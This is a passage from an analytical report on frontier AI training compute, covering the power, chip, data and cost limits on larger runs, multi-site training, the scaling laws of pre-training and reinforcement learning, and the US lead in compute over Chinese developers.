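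Companies also seldom give a whole machine to one run. Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned supercomputers with the largest training runs from 2019 to 2025, and found that the machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the runs required. If SpaceXAI kept to that ratio at Colossus 2, its largest run would come to about 9×10^26 FLOP, less than twice Grok 4's. But xAI has used a much larger share of a machine before. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit format, Grok 3 would have needed 100,000 H100s for 116 days, and Colossus had been running at that size for only about five months when the model came out. The second premise of the argument for a lasting US lead therefore holds for what the sites allow, which is a run five to ten times the size of Grok 4's, but it is mostly unknown whether anyone has used them for one that large.

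### What limits larger runs

Electricity is the first limit builders meet. Putting up a gigawatt site takes about two years, but US grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The operators have to check whether nearby lines and power plants can handle the load, and often have to add to them. John Ketchum, who runs the US utility NextEra, has said that some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Ten gigawatts is more than any US transmission corridor can carry over long distances, as the largest carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts. Sudden changes in a load that size can also destabilise the grid. Epoch AI expects the power needed for the largest training run to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and to reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by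 2030.

Chips are less of a constraint on a single run than on the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more computing power than all of Colossus 2 has. But the largest runs grow fivefold a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold. Longer runs make up part of the difference, and the rest has to come from giving each run a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Even so, Pilz and colleagues calculated that the two-million-chip machine they projected for 2030 would take between 1% and 27% of that year's production. The range is wide because they did not know how fast factories would expand.

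The memory of AI chips has improved more slowly than their computing speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured two decades of Nvidia's data center chips. The 16-bit speed of the best chips doubled every 1.4 years, while the size and speed of their memory doubled only about every 3.3 years. Speed therefore grows about fivefold in the time it takes memory to double. Unless engineers get chips to do more work with each number they fetch from memory, newer chips will spend more of their time waiting for data, and a count of H100 equivalents will overstate their advantage over an H100.

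Data becomes a problem because the six-operations rule ties training compute to the number of tokens. A million-chip run would use 800 times V3's training compute. If a developer split that increase equally between model size and data, the model would use roughly a trillion parameters per token and train on about 420 trillion tokens, each about 28 times V3's figure. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch knew in 2025, on just over 30 trillion. A developer can repeat the same text, at some loss, or train a larger model on less text than would be ideal. It can also have models write new training material. Epoch expects much of the computing power in very large runs to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

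Batch size limits how many chips can usefully train one model at once. A batch is the text the model processes between one update of its parameters and the next. Adding chips means either a larger batch or less work for each chip per update, and chips with less work spend a larger share of their time exchanging results. Beyond a critical size, a larger batch hardly improves the update, so the extra computing is mostly wasted. Epoch draws on Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical size grows with roughly the square root of the total number of training tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, compared with at most 63 million for V3. For 420 trillion tokens, the same rule gives a batch of about half a billion tokens and 830,000 updates, or nine seconds per update in a 90-day run. That is enough time for the chips to exchange results, so batch size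 should not prevent a million-chip run.

Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Suppose that each chip, or a part it depends on, fails once every five years on average. A machine with 100,000 chips then has a failure every 26 minutes, and one with a million has a failure every two and a half minutes. If the whole machine had to stop for two minutes each time, the smaller one would lose about 7% of its time and the larger one about 43%. Engineers regularly save copies of the model so that a failure destroys only the work since the last copy, and they keep spare chips ready. At a million chips, they also need ways to replace a failed part without stopping everything else. The newest sites can have fewer failures for the same computing power because they need fewer chips. A million H100 equivalents can mean only 400,000 B300s.

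The cost of a run depends on who owns the chips. Renting a million H100 equivalents for 90 days would cost $4.3 billion at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price V3. An owner would pay less. If Oracle spreads the estimated $31.2 billion cost of Abilene over five years, 90 days come to about $1.5 billion before electricity. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A leading developer can therefore afford such a run, but it could not use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments for three months. Each generation of models also costs more to train. Epoch finds that a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so fivefold growth in training compute still raises the cost of a run about 3.5-fold.

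### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can try to split a training run across several sites. Microsoft is building its linked Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin to do this. Together they could perform 3.3×10^27 FLOP in 90 days in 16-bit format, compared with 2.1×10^27 for the Georgia site alone.

The usual way to train across sites extends what groups of chips already do inside one building. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the batch, and the sites pool their corrections to the model after every step. Only this exchange has to travel between sites, because the much heavier traffic between chips that each hold part of the same copy stays within one site.

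Epoch tested the idea on paper with an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia, each near an existing gas plant with spare capacity. The sites would hold 3.7 million Nvidia chips and do 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, use 4 trillion of them for each token, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step would take about five seconds, and Epoch allowed at most a quarter of a second for the exchange between sites, to keep the run from taking more than 5% longer than on a single site.

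The volume of data is a bigger problem than the distance between sites. Light in optical fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds to cross the whole 4,800-kilometre network. The corrections for 72 trillion parameters have to be sent in the remaining time, which requires a connection of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch estimated that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

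That figure may be too low. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Some of that fibre probably carries ordinary cloud traffic. But Microsoft can afford even $10 billion, given that its two Fairwater sites cost an estimated $38 billion.

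The practical evidence is weaker than the calculation. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 on several supercomputers. Nvidia tested the method in two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart, about the distance between the Fairwater sites, but its model had 340 billion parameters, half the size of V3. Nobody has publicly shown a run of more than 10^27 FLOP over such distances.

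Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. A distant site can generate answers with its own copy of the model and send back only the text and scores, which are a tiny fraction of the data in a full set of corrections. As this stage takes a larger share of training, the number of chips on one campus matters less and the company's total matters more.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Splitting a run across distant sites adds long network links that can fail, complicates saving and restarting the model, and might not work with a future training method that needs more communication between sites. It also doesn't lower the cost of the run or increase the supply of chips and data. Epoch considers training over the ordinary internet, on chips that many separate people own, technically feasible but unlikely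 to gather enough computing power this decade to match the leading developers.

### How many tenfold steps remain

The table starts from a speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5×10^26 FLOP, and shows what each further factor of ten would take at 35% utilisation in 8-bit format. The power figures start from Colossus 2's power use per H100 equivalent and assume that efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured. The costs use Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and cover the whole site, which the owner could keep using after the run.

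| Training compute | Assumed date | Length of run | H100 equivalents | IT power | Cost of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^27 | end of 2026 | 90 days | 0.9 million | 0.8 GW | $30 billion |
| 5×10^28 | mid-2028 | 90 days | 9 million | 5 GW | $190 billion |
| 5×10^28 | mid-2028 | 9 months | 3 million | 1.7 GW | $63 billion |
| 5×10^29 | mid-2030 | 90 days | 92 million | 28 GW | $1,060 billion |
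| 5×10^29 | mid-2030 | 9 months | 31 million | 9 GW | $350 billion |

Colossus 2 and Abilene are already large enough for the first step. To take it, a developer would have to devote one of the two sites entirely to the training run for three months and reach higher utilisation in 8-bit format than DeepSeek did.

The second step looks feasible before 2030. Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100 equivalents once complete, and a site of that size could do 5×10^28 FLOP in about seven and a half months. To finish sooner, a company would have to link two or three such sites. A run this large would also need thousands of trillions of tokens, or a way to use most of the computing power for reinforcement learning.

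The third tenfold step is probably out of reach by 2030, though developers could complete part of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports an earlier estimate by Epoch's researchers that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be possible by then, on tens of millions of H100 equivalents drawing 5 gigawatts. That is 400 times Grok 4's training compute, or about two and a half tenfold steps. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025. To complete the third step in nine months, a single developer would need about twice that many, and 9 gigawatts to power them, almost certainly from several grids.

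## Whether more computing power yields better models

The case for premise 3, that more training compute yields clearly better models, starts from a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In pre-training, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its error, or loss, is high when it gave a low probability to the token that really came next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues observed that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its training compute grow, and that the curve holds over several orders of magnitude, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. The curve is a power law, often written like this:

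loss = E + A × C^(−b)

C is training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the formula to the results of smaller runs to find E, A and b, and then use it to forecast the results of larger ones.

Suppose that b is 0.15 and that a run of 10^24 FLOP leaves an avoidable error (the part above E) of 1.00. Ten times the compute multiplies this error by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71. The avoidable error is then 0.71 at 10^25 FLOP, 0.50 at 10^26 and 0.35 at 10^27. Each tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining avoidable error, so the absolute reductions shrink. A second reduction of 0.29, from 0.71 to 0.42, would take 35 times the compute. The newest sites allow a run five to ten times the size of Grok 4's, which on these assumptions would cut the avoidable error by 21% to 29%.

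The curve also depends on how developers divide the compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing the model faster than the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that both should grow at the same pace. A better split lowers the loss without more compute, so better methods can improve models even under the basic scaling law.

### Prediction error and useful ability

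Buyers care about what a model can do, which its loss measures only indirectly. In the example above, the first tenfold increase multiplies the probability the model gives the right token by about 1.34, on average over all the text. Much of that text is easy to predict, and the average is a poor guide to whether a program the model writes will run.

Whether a user notices an improvement in a model depends partly on how many steps the task has. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never succeed, and one that gets 95% right will still fail more than 99 times in 100. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step, however, raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. Both improvements halve the error rate per step, but a user would notice only the second on this task and only the first on a task with one step.

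Some evidence links compute directly to test results. Over eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow treats them as a natural experiment, because Meta's methods can't have changed much in that time. The larger models did better on benchmarks, and the relationship was regular enough to forecast what ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should achieve. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about that much, matched or slightly beat the forecast.

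Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that the returns had been shrinking for years. He points out that GPT-4 raised OpenAI's best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from roughly 70% to 86.4%, a smaller gain than the previous generation made, and cost more than ten times as much to train. But scores can't keep rising by equal amounts on a test that stops at 100%. GPT-4 removed more than half of the remaining errors on MMLU, which is more than the scaling law in the example would predict for ten times the compute. Grogan's claim that pre-training is no longer the only way to make models more capable is better supported.

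### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Meta's eight models shared most of their methods, so scale explains most of the differences between them. Models from different companies are harder to compare this way, and sometimes the one with less compute is better. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows two pairs of US models released at most a month apart.

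| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | Index score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | likely | 138.7 | 135.4–140.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | likely | 141.6 | 139.0–143.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | speculative | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | speculative | 150.0 | none |

GPT-5's score has no range because it is a fixed point of the scale. Grok 4 used an estimated 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower. OpenAI's best score rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so 2.6 points is about three months of progress at that pace.

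The compute figures could be badly wrong. If Epoch's estimate is three times too high for Grok 4 and three times too low for GPT-5, then GPT-5 used more compute and there is no discrepancy to explain. The comparison between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to dismiss. Shortly after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. Unless Epoch has greatly overestimated Grok 3's compute, xAI used several times as much as Anthropic for a model that was probably no better, though the two models' ranges overlap slightly, so Grok 3 may have been just as good.

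Training compute is therefore not a reliable way to rank different companies' models. A developer with better methods can make up for several times less compute, at least for a while. The extra compute may still have improved Grok 4. Testing this would require xAI to train the same model again with a seventh of the compute and compare the two, and the scaling results suggest that the smaller version would be worse. OpenAI may also have spent more compute than xAI on earlier experiments, which the figures don't include, and then needed less for the final run.

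### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI had tried simply scaling up with GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train on several clusters because no single one had enough compute. The model was expensive to run, and OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for its older GPT-4o.

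Customers could get better results than GPT-4.5's from other companies for less money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected from its pre-training compute, despite some headlines that scaling was dead. But reinforcement learning now offered the same improvement much more cheaply.

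Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training (all the later stages, including reinforcement learning). In Epoch's illustration, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million without spending more on post-training. Epoch stresses that the factor of ten is rough, since it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

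OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model and released it as GPT-5. It could have applied them to GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes longer to generate answers in training, which makes every experiment slower and more expensive. OpenAI was also short of good training tasks, which take time to design. Grogan takes GPT-5 as proof that the best models "no longer" require massive spending on pre-training. Epoch drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. When post-training is 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but the next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months, so the cheap increases would run out within about a year. After that, further progress from reinforcement learning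 would need large sites, just as pre-training does.

### How reinforcement learning scales

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, 3.75% of what its pre-training took. It adds that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch's estimate of total training compute rose only 1.4-fold between the two Grok models, while the index score rose by almost nine points. If xAI kept the pre-training the same, these figures imply that reinforcement learning grew from about 5% of Grok 3's compute to a third of Grok 4's.

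Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, wanted to know whether developers can forecast the results of such increases as they do in pre-training. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems. After every 100 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of these, and the researchers recorded the share that were correct, called the pass rate. Its growth followed an S-shaped curve:

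pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 chip-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 40% at 2,000 hours, 56% at 20,000 and just under 60% at 200,000. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds 3. Near the ceiling, ten times the compute removes about 90% of the remaining gap, compared with 29% of the avoidable error in the pre-training example. Reinforcement learning on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore improves the model quickly at first and then hardly at all. In the experiments B was often close to 2, which makes the levelling off more abrupt.

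The height of the ceiling depends on the method. The researchers first tested changes one at a time in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. One of the largest gains came from using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. In their set-up, some chips generate answers while others update the model, and the two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of the two probabilities, and small rounding errors can distort it. Changing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised the ceiling. Other popular techniques mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones.

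The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and compared it with methods from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax and the French company Mistral. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. To test their forecasts, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run and extended it to 100,000. The model's actual results stayed close to the curve. A forecast for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also held when extended from 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

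Both forecasts extended only two to three times beyond the data, whereas pre-training researchers extend their curves much further. The experiments also used problems whose answers a program can check, and measured progress on the same kind of problem. A developer can't use a curve for maths to predict how much better the model will become at, say, managing a project.

Two other results from the study support premise 3 more directly. Letting the model write longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens, slowed its progress at first but raised the performance it could eventually reach. Starting from a larger model also raised that limit, and Llama 4 Scout surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Both changes use more compute per answer, so a developer short of chips will find them harder to make.

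Khatri and colleagues left open how pre-training affects what comes after it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters are already good enough to be informative and researchers can afford to train many of them. The models learned to predict moves in human games, then practised writing out lines of play before choosing a move. In the last stage they did reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. The researchers tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and summarised the results in a joint law:

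score = f(pre-training loss) + g × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it was larger for models pre-trained on more games. A model with better pre-training therefore scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster. The law describes the steep middle of the S-shaped curve and has no ceiling, because most of the runs ended before their curves levelled off.

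With a small budget, the best strategy was to spend nearly everything on pre-training, since reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues made this budget comparison only in chess, but they also trained a language model of 1 billion parameters on maths and again found that longer pre-training led to higher scores after reinforcement learning and to faster improvement. The chess runs were millions of times smaller than those of the leading companies, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But if the pattern does, the two stages complement each other, and a company that cuts back on pre-training will eventually get less out of reinforcement learning too.

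It is less certain how far reinforcement learning improves a model beyond the tasks it practises. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training also sometimes improved the models' first attempts but made their solutions less varied. This may be why the trained models usually solved fewer maths problems than the originals when both had 1,024 attempts at each. Across 16 answers per question, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different approaches after training, down from 3.24.

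Training did not always reduce variety. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved before, training on maths raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers also used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but on hard puzzles it also reinforced wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of scaling forecasts varied with the training data and the task. More compute for reinforcement learning reliably improves the skills the developer trains for, so a company that wants a generally better model has to build many kinds of training tasks.

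### The runs behind the 2026 models

OpenAI returned to larger training runs in 2026, as Epoch had expected. It trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that in September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 chips at Abilene in its largest run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online next.

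OpenAI hasn't given the run's total compute in FLOP, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. Epoch's figures for Abilene imply that each chip there is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, they would do about 7×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit format or 1.4×10^27 in 8-bit. That is 10 to 20 times GPT-5's estimated compute, but at most about three times Grok 4's. The run used only about as many chips as two of Abilene's eight buildings hold.

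OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (work to make a model behave as its developers intend), and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. The improvement over GPT-5 was clearly large. But methods also changed in the year between the two models, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show how much of the improvement came from the new methods and how much from the chips.

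Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a similar case with even less information. Anthropic said the model's capabilities had increased so much that the company decided against a general release. From Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the training run took around 10^27 FLOP, which would be 30 times Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He expected that more or better pre-training explained much of the improvement. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this guess and notes that 10^27 FLOP is about what the long-run trend in training compute would predict. If the guess is right, compute grew by an ordinary amount, and Anthropic's methods probably contributed a good deal to the unusually large gain in ability. There seem to be no usable public estimates for Anthropic's Claude Fable models or for Google's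 Gemini 4.

Meta has emphasised methods over size. When it released Muse Spark in April 2026, it claimed to have matched the capabilities of its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, and said that its reinforcement learning now gave "smooth, predictable gains", as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta treats this efficiency as preparation for larger runs, since it presented Muse Spark as the first in a series in which each generation has to prove the methods before the company trains a larger model.

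The owners of the largest sites don't necessarily have the best models. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but in the summer of 2026 SemiAnalysis described the frontier as close to a two-way race between OpenAI and Anthropic. It put SpaceXAI's sales of computing capacity to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Premise 3 therefore holds for a single company: with the methods it has, more compute will give it a better model, though each further gain requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last. Compute is a much less reliable predictor of which of two companies will have the better model when the difference in their compute is less than about tenfold.

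### How developers divide their compute

A company can use a large site for one big training run, for experiments, for serving users, or for generating training data. These uses compete for the same chips, and only the big training run needs most of the site to work as a single machine.

Experiments can use far more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, more than to final training runs and serving users combined. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion that year on compute for research and development. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's final run cost somewhat less than $500 million, which would be under a tenth of that total. The split has probably changed since, because GPT-6 Astra's final run was much larger than GPT-5's.

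Large sites allow more experiments as well as larger training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. By the same method, Colossus 2 could now do so more than 60 times a month. Developers can therefore test many ideas at a size that in 2023 was the limit for a finished product. Size matters because, as Khatri and colleagues found, a method that does better in a short run can do worse in a long one. Their whole study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, which would take all the chips at Abilene about an hour.

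Serving users funds everything else, and the cost of doing so affects which models are worth training. A larger model costs more per answer, as GPT-4.5's prices showed. Epoch suggests that this may be one more reason OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller, but it is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could also have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

Generating training data uses the chips in the same way as serving users, except that the answers go back into training. Reinforcement learning requires such answers, and developers can also have older models write text for newer ones to learn from, or check the newer models' work. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models helped significantly to supervise the training. Epoch points out that this makes training compute harder to define. If a large model writes the data for a small one, it is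 unclear whether the large model's own training should count towards the small one's total. Most published estimates leave it out, so they can understate the computing a company needed to produce the small model if it built both.

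## How much computing power Chinese developers have

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, December 2026) projects that, at the end of 2026, the chips in the United States have about 11 times the computing power of those in China. The ratio is about 8 to 1 if each chip is counted toward the country of the company that uses it. The top five US developers have about 10 times the computing power of the top five Chinese developers, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. Pilz and Khan favour tighter export controls, as does their publisher, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, but their national ratios are close to the 7 to 1 and 9 to 1 that Freedom Frequency and Parrack gave in the autumn. Premise 1, that US developers have far more computing power, holds under all of these estimates.

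### By location, by user and by developer

If a Chinese company rents every chip in a Malaysian data center, those chips count as Malaysia's in a count by location but as China's in a count by user. The difference is large because Chinese companies rent so much computing power abroad. If the US total were the same in both counts, Chinese companies would be using about 1.4 times the computing power located in China.

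The ratio of US to Chinese developers' computing power matters most for who can train the best model. The AI Futures Project supposed that pooling computing power in China would shrink the gap between the leading projects to two to one or less. Pilz and Khan find no sign of this. In their central estimates, the five US developers hold a slightly larger share of their country's computing power than the five Chinese developers hold of theirs. Their interval for the ratio between developers allows for equal shares, but two to one is far outside it.

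Pilz and Khan project that DeepSeek will have 35,000 B300 equivalents at the end of 2026, or 87,500 H100 equivalents at 2.5 per B300. OpenAI's site at Abilene has 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 12 times as many, and even the ageing Colossus 1 has three times DeepSeek's total. Anthropic can use about 1.1 million at New Carlisle and Colossus 1 alone. If Amodei was roughly right in January 2025 that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major US companies, the gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic has widened at least fourfold in two years.

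DeepSeek still has far more chips than it needed for V3. If it used all 87,500 H100 equivalents for a single 90-day training run, at 35% utilisation in 16-bit format, it could perform about 2.4×10^26 FLOP. That is 70 times V3's training compute and about half of Grok 4's. But this would leave no chips for other work, and all of them would have to be on one site or closely linked.

The US advantage is smaller in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data from their memory. Pilz and Khan estimate it at about 6 to 1. A model answering users spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so bandwidth often limits inference more than processing speed does. Chinese developers are therefore somewhat better equipped to run models than a count of H100 equivalents suggests, including during the part of reinforcement learning in which a model writes answers.

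### Where the chips come from

In April 2026, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that all the AI chips Chinese companies could use, including rented ones, were equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. That is about a seventh of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide.

| Source of chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
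|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after they had finished. Their ranges are so wide that some of this agreement must be luck, and ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude.

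According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, China had 1.59 million petaFLOP per second of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). If the speech means 16-bit speed, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with a total of 1.8 million for ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China.

The total has grown since April, but only slightly by American standards. A forecast from earlier in the year was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300 equivalents in all of 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. The central figure equals 800,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than Abilene alone has.

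The legal purchases are the best-documented part of ChinaTalk's count, because the sellers are public companies. Before the first controls in October 2022, China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equal to only 62,000 H100 equivalents. Over the next year it bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, the versions with slower connections, which added 155,000. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which it slowed down much more. China bought about 1.5 million of them by April 2025, adding 224,000 H100 equivalents. The H20 has only about 15% of the processing speed of Nvidia's H200, but it has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 at inference.

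Estimates of smuggling are much less reliable. ChinaTalk takes its figure for 2024, about 140,000 chips, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that gives a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew the unknown quantities at random 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents. The median had been 240,000, but it rose by 30% after news broke of an alleged scheme at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

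Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimates smuggling twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. Its evidence of diversion includes Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia.

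The real total may be well above ChinaTalk's. In December 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is IT power, it would be about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 1's power use per chip, or 1.9 million at Abilene's. The lower figure is near the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggling. But "restricted" could include chips that China bought before the rules covered them, so the two estimates may not cover the same chips. Smuggled chips are harder to use in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

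Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power from Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, which together equal 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip company T-Head has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are so much slower that they equal only 70,500 H100s. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each add the equivalent of 25,000 to 45,000 H100s. These conversions rely on the speeds the makers advertise, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach them.

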